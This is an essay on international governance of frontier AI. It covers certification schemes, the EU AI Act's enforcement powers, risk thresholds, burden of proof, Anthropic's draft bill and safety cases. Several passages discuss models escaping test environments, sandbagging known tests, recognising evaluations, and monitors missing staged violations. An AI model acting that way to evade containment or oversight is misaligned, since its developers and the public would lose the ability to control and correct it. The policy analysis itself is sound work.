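Advocates of an "ICAO for AI" also argued in 2026 that governments could agree on common safety standards and leave export controls and access to computing power to separate talks. They cite the Chicago conference of 1944, where the United States wanted open skies and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never fully settled that dispute and left it to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, where their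 interests coincided. Common AI standards could help a growing industry of private auditors, which lacks a globally recognised benchmark to audit against. The advocates also praise aviation's practice of separating accident investigation from legal liability, which encourages pilots and manufacturers to report their mistakes.

An organisation that audits regulators does not examine particular aircraft, so it can certify a regulator that is generally competent but makes a disastrous mistake. For example, the US regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and most other countries relied on its judgement. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, many other countries followed, and the US regulator grounded it two days after China did.

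In the aviation case, other national regulators could correct the mistake because each had kept the right to refuse the aircraft. That safeguard works for products that authorities can ground, and a country could likewise block a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. But no foreign regulator can withdraw published weights, and none would get the chance to stop a model that escaped from a test environment during training. For decisions about publishing weights or training a model, certifying only the country looks too weak, and a second judgement would have to come beforehand.

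The threat of trade limits is also much less credible against a large economy. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that Trager and colleagues also use as a model, has in recent years blacklisted only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Most countries seem unlikely to refuse American or Chinese goods because an AI organisation had withdrawn a certificate. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft, so a government could avoid its rules by moving a risky project into its defence ministry.

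*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, proposes a narrower and probably stronger form of pressure. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulators and help to harmonise their rules. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified that country's system for regulating frontier AI. Customs officers would find it far easier to identify a shipment of chips than a car designed with an uncertified model. The supply chain is also very concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

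The threat of losing certification, which Belfield's proposal relies on, works best on countries that cannot make their own chips. The United States controls much of the chip supply chain, so it has little to fear from losing its certificate, and China has good reason to build a separate supply chain. The agreement would reliably stop frontier training from spreading to new countries, but it is much less clear whether it could be enforced against the United States and China, which already do most of that training.

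### Linked testing institutes

Governments could also rely on their own testing institutes and connect them. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched what is in effect the mildest version of this, a network of AI safety institutes to compare testing methods. The network cannot approve or refuse a model.

 

A stronger version would make testing compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for US federal law. Khan (2026), in a close reading of the same title, explains that under the blueprint the US institute would have to test a model before release but could not block the release. If other governments adopted the same rule and their institutes shared results, several states would learn about a dangerous model before the public could use it. The developer would still make the final decision, unless some other law allowed a government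 to step in.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it decided the risks were unacceptable.

The institutes already employ people who know how to test models, so governments would not have to build an agency from nothing. Spreading the work among them also partly answers a common objection to licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that any single licensing body could understand all the risks from a general-purpose technology. He also worries about political pressure on it from the industry and from groups opposed to AI. He would leave much of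 the verification of safety claims to private organisations. In a network, one institute could specialise in biology and another in cyberattacks, and private testers could work for either.

But institutes can disagree. If each can only publish its findings, a developer can cite the most favourable report and release the model anyway. If any one of them can order a pause, the most cautious institute decides for everyone, and a government could use its institute to hold back a foreign competitor. Scholefield and colleagues' network needs a rule for combining its members' judgements, which would make it more like the councils described above. Supporters of the weaker version, in which institutes only publish, can fairly answer that shared results are useful even without a joint decision, because each government can act under its own law with better information.

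### A coalition that controls its market

Countries without frontier developers could still influence safety decisions because they have customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that middle powers should make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. Developers would have to pass testing before deployment and submit to independent audits. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. These governments would pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. They would agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

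The coalition could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing, which is its main attraction while neither accepts binding rules. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* develops the idea into a treaty that would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The threshold is meant to be high enough for the signatories to put pressure on the superpowers, but low enough to reach without them. On rough figures for 2025, the EU and India alone would just meet it, with a little over a fifth of output and somewhat more than a fifth of the population.

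Commentators on middle powers disagree about how much influence such a group could have. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* observes that no middle power can match the United States or China across all the layers of AI, from chips to applications. It argues that collective effort is crucial but should stay modest, preserving choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that safety advocates should appeal to these countries' national interests instead of asking them to promote global governance. A ministry that fears falling behind may be reluctant to keep the best models out of its country.

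Developers also depend on the coalition, though, because they have spent enormous sums on training and need foreign revenue to recover them. A large bloc with a common rule would therefore be expensive to ignore. The coalition's more serious weakness is timing, since it controls sales and the break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing. It could ask for evidence about training and internal use as a condition of sale, but a company that planned to keep its most capable model in-house would have no reason to comply. Market access is therefore a poor basis for decisions about training, though it is a plausible one for decisions about release.

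### One project that builds and judges

Under the remaining proposal, member states would create a single international project to train the largest models and forbid anyone else to do so, which would remove most applicants. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) describe a secure, safety-focused laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of the laboratory's work among themselves. Bilge's draft treaty provides for a joint laboratory with a similar purpose.

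The idea dates back to at least 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all the dangerous stages of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this approach an international monopoly and think governments should consider it again for AI, mainly because it would simplify monitoring. If every large training run outside the project is illegal, inspectors only have to find out whether such a run exists, not whether it is safe enough. A monopoly could, however, erode national sovereignty somewhat. They conclude that it is too early to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than inspections of national projects or a nonproliferation regime.

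A monopoly would also remove much of the pressure to hurry, because it could delay a model for more tests without the risk of losing customers to a rival.

However, the same institution would train the model and decide whether it was safe to continue. Its leaders would have budgets and reputations at stake, and mistakenly refusing to continue with a safe model would be a failure of their own project. American experience with nuclear power suggests that this conflict of interest is a real problem. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. After years of complaints about that conflict, Congress divided the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate one. An AI project could separate the two roles from the start by having an inspectorate that reports to member states instead of the project's director. The separation would be only partial, since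 the project and the inspectorate would still answer to the same governments.

The risks of theft and misuse are harder to separate. Anyone who stole the project's weights, or gained control of its leadership, would have the most capable AI in the world and no comparable rival. Supporters answer that a few sites are easier to protect than a dozen competing companies. They may be right about theft, but site security does not help much against misuse by whoever controls the project.

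Belfield's version starts with the United States and its allies, in partnership with private companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the partnership absorbs the remaining projects in the fourth phase and makes agreements with adversaries in the fifth. This order is politically easier, because allies already share secrets and control most of the chip supply. But China would watch a rival bloc concentrate its computing power for years before receiving an offer. Belfield hopes that a joint project would be less adversarial than one run by a single state or by large technology companies, but China might consider it just as adversarial.

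### What the European Commission can do now

The EU is the nearest working example of an international body with legal power over individual models. Its 27 member states have given the European Commission, the EU's executive, the exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

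Four articles of the Act set out the process. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then use its other powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of member states' representatives. The alert does not bind the Commission, and the panel cannot end an inquiry once it has started.

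Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the board. The office can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and can require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means.

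Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, or reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are effectively orders, because a developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if it offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

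The Commission does not have to announce every request for documents, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it has used these powers. A forced withdrawal would be hard to hide, and none appears to have happened in the first four months, but it is too early to conclude much from that. Ordering an American company to withdraw a model would probably start a trade dispute with Washington, and nobody yet knows how the Commission would weigh that against the safety risk.

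The EU example shows that governments can let a common body act against a particular product without each having a veto. The Commission decides, the member states' board advises, and the experts warn of risks. But the EU had a single market, a binding court and decades of shared law before it wrote these rules, and a new AI agency created by treaty would have none of these.

Developers also do not need the Commission's approval to begin a training run or release a model. The Act exempts systems and models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recall would do little about weights that a developer had already published.

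The table sets out the proposals and the EU's rules by who decides and what they judge.

| Proposal | Decider | Object certified | Role of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors; a two-power council can overrule it | Training runs | No vote; members may answer attempts at superintelligence with sanctions or, as a last resort, force |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Agency staff; an elected council of 15 for exemptions | Training runs | No access to advanced AI chips |
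| Trager and colleagues | International organisation for countries; national regulators for models | A country's system of regulation | Trade limits on AI-related goods and inputs |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | International agency for countries; national regulators for models | A country's system of regulation | No imports of advanced chips |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer, after compulsory testing by the US institute | None; the institute tests models but cannot block them | Outside the scheme, which is national |
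| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of AI safety institutes | Models and developers above a threshold | Depends on the incentives that members agree |
| LaForge and Orr's coalition | Participating governments, using tests and audits | Models for sale in their markets | Their developers must comply in order to sell |
| MAGIC | The joint project and its member states | The project's own models | No guaranteed share of the benefits |
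| EU AI Act | European Commission, after release | No advance certificate; the Commission can restrict or withdraw models | Their developers must comply in order to sell; their governments have no vote |

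## How safe is safe enough

Whoever decides needs a standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Few people would object, but an official deciding an application would still not know how small the risks must be. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this question by limiting the size of training runs, but the question arises again under the exemption for anything the Director-General considers safe.

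### Kinds of standard

The most direct standard is a maximum probability for a defined harm. A treaty might require, for example, that a model have no more than a one in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 50 people within a year of its release. The deciding body would have to know how likely that is, given the model's abilities, its safeguards and the number of people who will use it. A developer could meet such a limit and still do great damage if the definition of harm is narrow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, "in a single incident", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Thousands of small thefts might not count under that definition, even if they added up to several billion dollars.

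A body could instead refuse any model with a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. It would need a complete list of such capabilities and tests that reliably reveal them. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do the test tasks is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. The standard would therefore produce more false refusals as models improve. It could also produce false approvals, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the known tests in a way that customers could reverse with a little extra training.

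Another approach allows dangerous capabilities if the safeguards are strong enough for them. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei asked in November for legislation that would stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. The body would have to know what the model can do and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. If the rules only listed required safeguards, a developer could install them all and still sell a model that a determined user could quickly misuse.

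Anthropic already applies a version of this standard to itself. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January 2027 to protect the weights better and bring the model's behaviour closer to what it intends. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient by then. For now, Anthropic decides what counts as sufficient, but a treaty would give that decision to someone else.

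A more permissive standard requires only that a new model add no risk beyond that of models already available. Refusing a model achieves little if a criminal can get the same help from one that anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act adopts this standard in part, since it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". To apply the standard, the body would need to know what every available model can do, including models from countries outside the agreement. It would also have to accept the existing level of risk, so wrongly approving one dangerous model could justify approving others that are equally dangerous. If imprecise tests let each model be 5 per cent riskier than the last, the permitted risk would double after about 15 models. Comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date would prevent this gradual increase.

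The easiest standard to apply is whether the developer followed a required process, such as running certain tests, hiring an independent evaluator and publishing a report. The body could check this from records, without forming its own view of the danger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers lawmakers this kind of limit as one option for restraining an agency. The agency could act if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent or short of time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on "its own assessment of risk". That would protect a developer from a hostile government, but if the evaluator followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion, the agency's experts could not correct it.

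### A rule for approving or refusing

How strict any of these standards should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe. Approving an unsafe model costs L, the loss it causes. Refusing a safe model costs B, the benefits it would have brought. Suppose that approving a safe model and refusing an unsafe one cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of p × L, while refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Approval is the better choice when

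p × L < (1 − p) × B, or p < B / (B + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50 per cent. If L is 1,000 times B, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The limit depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the body does not need to estimate either one separately. Someone who thinks an unsafe model could kill everyone will consider L so large that almost no frontier model could pass, while someone who expects nothing worse than a costly cyberattack might accept a risk of several per cent.

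The FRONTIER Act makes the same comparison in words, defining acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the definition does not specify whose benefits count, which matters much more in a treaty than in national law. Governments can agree about p and still vote differently, because each has its own B and L. A rival may also gain from the refusal itself, for instance because its companies get time to catch up. If that gain is R, approval must be worth more than R to the rival, so its limit falls to (B − R) / (B + L).

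The table gives four governments that all put p at 0.5 per cent. The units are arbitrary.

| Government | B | L | R | Limit on p | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's home state | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.99% | Approve |
| A state that would use the model little | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.10% | Refuse |
| A rival that would benefit from using the model | 10 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.20% | Refuse |
| A rival that gains more from the delay than from the model | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | Below zero | Refuse, even if p is zero |

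Better tests would not resolve these disagreements. If three-quarters of the damage fell on other countries and the home state ignored that damage, its L would drop to 250 and its limit would rise to 3.8 per cent. A treaty could bring the votes closer together by changing what each country stands to gain or lose. Sharing access to the model would raise B for countries without developers, and making the home state pay for damage abroad would raise its L. Members could also agree on a limit before they know whose model they will vote on next. None of this would persuade the government in the last row, which has a reason to refuse even a harmless model.

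### When waiting is worth it

The rule so far assumes that the body must answer at once. Suppose B is 1, L is 1,000 and a model has a p of 0.2 per cent. The expected loss is about 1 from refusing the model and 2 from approving it, so the body should refuse. Now suppose a further test would catch 90 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe ones. If the body follows the test result, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 0.2, from approving an unsafe model and about 0.05 from refusing a safe one. The total of 0.25 is about 0.75 less than the loss from refusing at once, so the test is worth running unless the delay would lose more than about three-quarters of the model's benefits. A model that passed would have a p of about 0.02 per cent, well under the limit.

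Delaying a model can make sense even if it is already under the limit. With a p of 0.05 per cent, immediate approval has an expected loss of 0.5, while testing first has an expected loss of 0.1 plus the loss from the delay.

These gains come from the new evidence, so waiting without learning anything causes delay and brings no benefit. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version in which its staff can still use the model for security and safety research once they consider it safe to use internally. As Mynavi News explains, the wait would give human researchers time to study a new model. Whether 14 or 90 days is long enough depends on how quickly researchers can learn something that would change the decision.

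Waiting is most valuable when the body cannot reverse an approval, as when a developer asks to publish a model's weights. If the body refuses this year, it can still approve the request next year.

### Numbers from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other dangerous industries do use numerical limits. The nuclear figures below are US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidelines. US and European authorities use the aviation figure when they certify large aircraft.

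| Field | Harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power | A large, early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Aviation | A particular system failure that would destroy the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion per hour of flight |
| FRONTIER Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No number; the risk must be "foreseeable" and "material" |

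Regulators based the aviation limit on past accident rates. Airliners had had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowed accident rate among them.

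The FRONTIER Act quantifies the size of the harm but not its probability. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine possible limits on probability, such as a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such a limit more principled than a list of forbidden capabilities, but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) similarly convert an overall tolerance for risk into paired levels of capability and safeguard performance. Once a model reaches a given capability level, its safeguards must perform at the matching level.

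Max Tegmark of MIT and three of his students suggested a much more ambitious calculation in 2025. They want companies to estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled accepting the first atomic bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly under one in three million. Under the rule above, a limit of one in three million would be appropriate if the loss were about three million times as large as the benefit.

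A risk limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each model or to all the models approved in a year. If a body approved 50 models a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 5 per cent. To keep the total for the year at 0.1 per cent, the body would have to limit the chance for each model to about one in 50,000.

Probably no one can estimate AI risk this precisely. Nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, which have failed many times, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure rate was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction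 from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 per cent. Even the nuclear figures have proved somewhat optimistic. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, about two and a half times the rate in the American guideline, although four of the five were in countries with different rules.

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that a rough estimate is often enough. If the limit is 0.1 per cent and credible estimates of a model's risk range from 1 to 10 per cent, the body can refuse approval without deciding which estimate is right. When the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the highest usually determines the result because it raises the average most. Three equally credible estimates of 0.01, 0.1 and 5 per cent average 1.7 per cent, which is 17 times the limit. Such uncertainty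 is therefore a reason for caution under the rule, because approving a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than refusing a safe one.

Researchers have also begun to make the estimates less arbitrary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. The inputs still come largely from expert judgement, but critics can challenge them one by one. A body that approves models without stating a number makes the same judgement less openly, because every approval implies that p is low enough.

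Aviation regulators use a compromise for risks that nobody can quantify. They require a software development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of an error become worse, rather than asking engineers to calculate the probability of an error. Developers understand AI models unusually poorly compared with other software, so a treaty would probably have to rely heavily on process too.

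A numerical limit would also tempt developers to choose convenient assumptions. In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds if a flight-control system wrongly pushed the nose down, but the crews in the two crashes did not regain control. An AI developer that needed an estimate below 0.1 per cent could choose from many such assumptions. A numerical limit therefore seems more useful for setting capability and safeguard levels in advance than as the final test for each application.

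In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of building AI depends on how developers build and test their models, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a deciding body could approve an application on condition that the developer takes specific steps to lower the risk.

### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the evidence will be too thin to show whether a model is above or below the limit. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model is refused if the developer must show that it is safe, and approved if the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

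The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include both approaches. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and wants tests clear enough to persuade the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The developer knows the most about its model and controls access to it, but it has little reason to look for problems if the model is approved by default.

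Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every situation, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A treaty that required developers to prove complete safety would therefore amount to a ban, which some supporters of a ban would welcome. A treaty meant to allow some models would have to require less, such as evidence that the risk is below a stated limit.

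Comparing AI models with other products does not settle who should carry the burden of proof, because US law treats those products differently. In June 2026, Amodei argued that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing like cars, aircraft and drugs, and that governments should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Makers of drugs and airliners must satisfy a regulator before selling them. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator must show a defect or a breach of the rules before it can force a recall. The arrangement for cars is easier to defend for a model offered as a service, which the developer can switch off, than for released weights, which it cannot recall.

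### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months after that essay, Anthropic was circulating a draft US bill that put most of the burden on the government, as Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, the government could stop the release or use of a model only to prevent foreseeable and imminent harm. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order one. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

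Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He added that the harm thresholds came directly from California law and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. The draft would also let a court halt a model's internal use. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the bill, called this a big improvement.

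Anthropic has some reason to fear that the executive branch would abuse emergency powers. The Trump administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that limiting emergency powers might make sense to someone who took safety seriously but did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

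The critics' strongest argument concerns what the department would have to prove. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed out that the court would not defer to the department's judgement, and that the department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The draft also explicitly tells the court to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer (B in the decision rule), but gives no such instruction about the harm from leaving the model running (L), which would count only in deciding whether the threshold is met. Calvin also objected that the bill appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models, which could leave Americans less protected than they are under existing law.

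The threshold excludes a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage, an example from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that AI-powered fraud would not count at all. Mowshowitz argues that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything. The damage it caused would not have been enough, since according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed by the leading developers had cost more than $1 billion or caused widespread deaths. But the test concerns future risk, so the department could still have argued that the same agents might soon do something much worse. The reported threshold has no number for probability, so it is unclear how likely that greater harm would have to be.

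The word "imminent" may be the greater obstacle. A training run that will produce a dangerous model in four months does not obviously pose an imminent risk, but a halt would be easiest and most effective at that stage. The model's weights may already be public by the time an attack is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk and makes the government justify its order, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce act first. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, and the developer can demand a fast hearing. The main practical difference is whether the model keeps running during the dispute. If a model's benefits are spread evenly over two years, a mistaken 45-day halt loses about 6 per cent of them. If L is still 1,000 times B and the halt would prevent the loss, the rule favours stopping the model once p exceeds about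 0.006 per cent. A temporary halt should therefore require much weaker evidence than a permanent refusal.

Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds and said the standard for a halt could not be "so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic had already used looser wording in a letter to California's governor dated the day before the leak. It proposed that a government be able to ask a court to block a model if a review found that it posed a "serious risk" (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*).

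Amodei's November principles went further, since they would let authorities stop training or deployment when a model lacked the safeguards required for its capabilities. Some lawmakers still considered them far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded that slowing down was not enough. But the November standard would give a regulator deciding on individual models a much lighter burden of proof than the October draft did, because the regulator could show that a required safeguard is missing or does not work without proving that a catastrophe is about to happen.

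## What evidence the decision would rest on

The developer could present its evidence as a safety case under any of these standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and argues that AI researchers should rethink how they have adopted it.

The developer begins with one claim about a particular system, setting and harm. It divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence. A reviewer looks for weak evidence and for gaps in the logic, since every smaller claim could be true while the main claim is false. The developer can respond with more evidence, another safeguard or a more modest claim. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It hoped for a checkable argument that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

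Safety cases can be used before a model is finished. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts training as part of development and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement learning run, in which a coding model practises long tasks and the training program rewards it for success. The treaty allows the run if it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious break-in at an outside organisation. The developer could make four arguments.

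| Sub-claim | Evidence the developer might offer | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | The latest checkpoint fails to break into mock company networks | Did the testers get the best out of the model, and will the result hold after another month of training? |
| The model is contained | The machines have no internet connection, and staff who tried to break out of the test environment failed | Were those staff as skilled as the model will be by the end of the run? |
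| The model is monitored | Monitors caught 90 of 100 staged violations in time to pause the run | Do the staged violations resemble what the model would do by itself? |
| The model can be trusted | It almost never breaks the rules in tests of its behaviour | Did it recognise the tests? |

If the model clearly lacks the capability for the whole run, the developer needs little other evidence. Suppose instead the model has become a skilled hacker. The developer estimates a 1 in 10 chance that it attempts a break-in during the run, a 1 in 20 chance that the attempt gets past the containment, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors miss it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit.

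The reviewer's best objection is that multiplying the two probabilities assumes monitoring is no more likely to fail when containment fails. A model skilled enough to escape containment is probably also harder to monitor. If the monitors missed half the attempts that got past containment, the combined probability would be 1 in 400, and the body should refuse.

OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in not to rely on containment alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developer intends. The company relies more on alignment once employees and customers start to use the model. A safety case for release would therefore need much better evidence for the fourth sub-claim than a safety case for training.

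### What OpenAI would require before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A treaty body might ask for something similar. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

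The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the practices that the post says such a case should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should also track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should repeatedly attack their own test environments with checkpoints from frontier runs to find gaps. Monitors should watch the model live, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before the model does harm. Developers should also keep transcripts of the model's actions in storage that nobody can edit. Those transcripts would be especially useful to an outside reviewer, because they would show what happened even if the developer wanted to give a different account.

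OpenAI's guidelines leave the most important choices to the developer. The summary of the guidelines gives no figure for how much a model can recognize tests before a training run should be blocked, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside the company or by customers. Under the wider process OpenAI described in November, a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may look at the result, but nobody outside OpenAI has to approve the move.

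OpenAI used this discretion in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. But OpenAI also decided how much evidence would be enough. It has since suggested that all leading developers share a set of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not proposed a pass mark. A treaty body could adopt much of this list, but would have to set the pass mark itself.

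### How much testing can show

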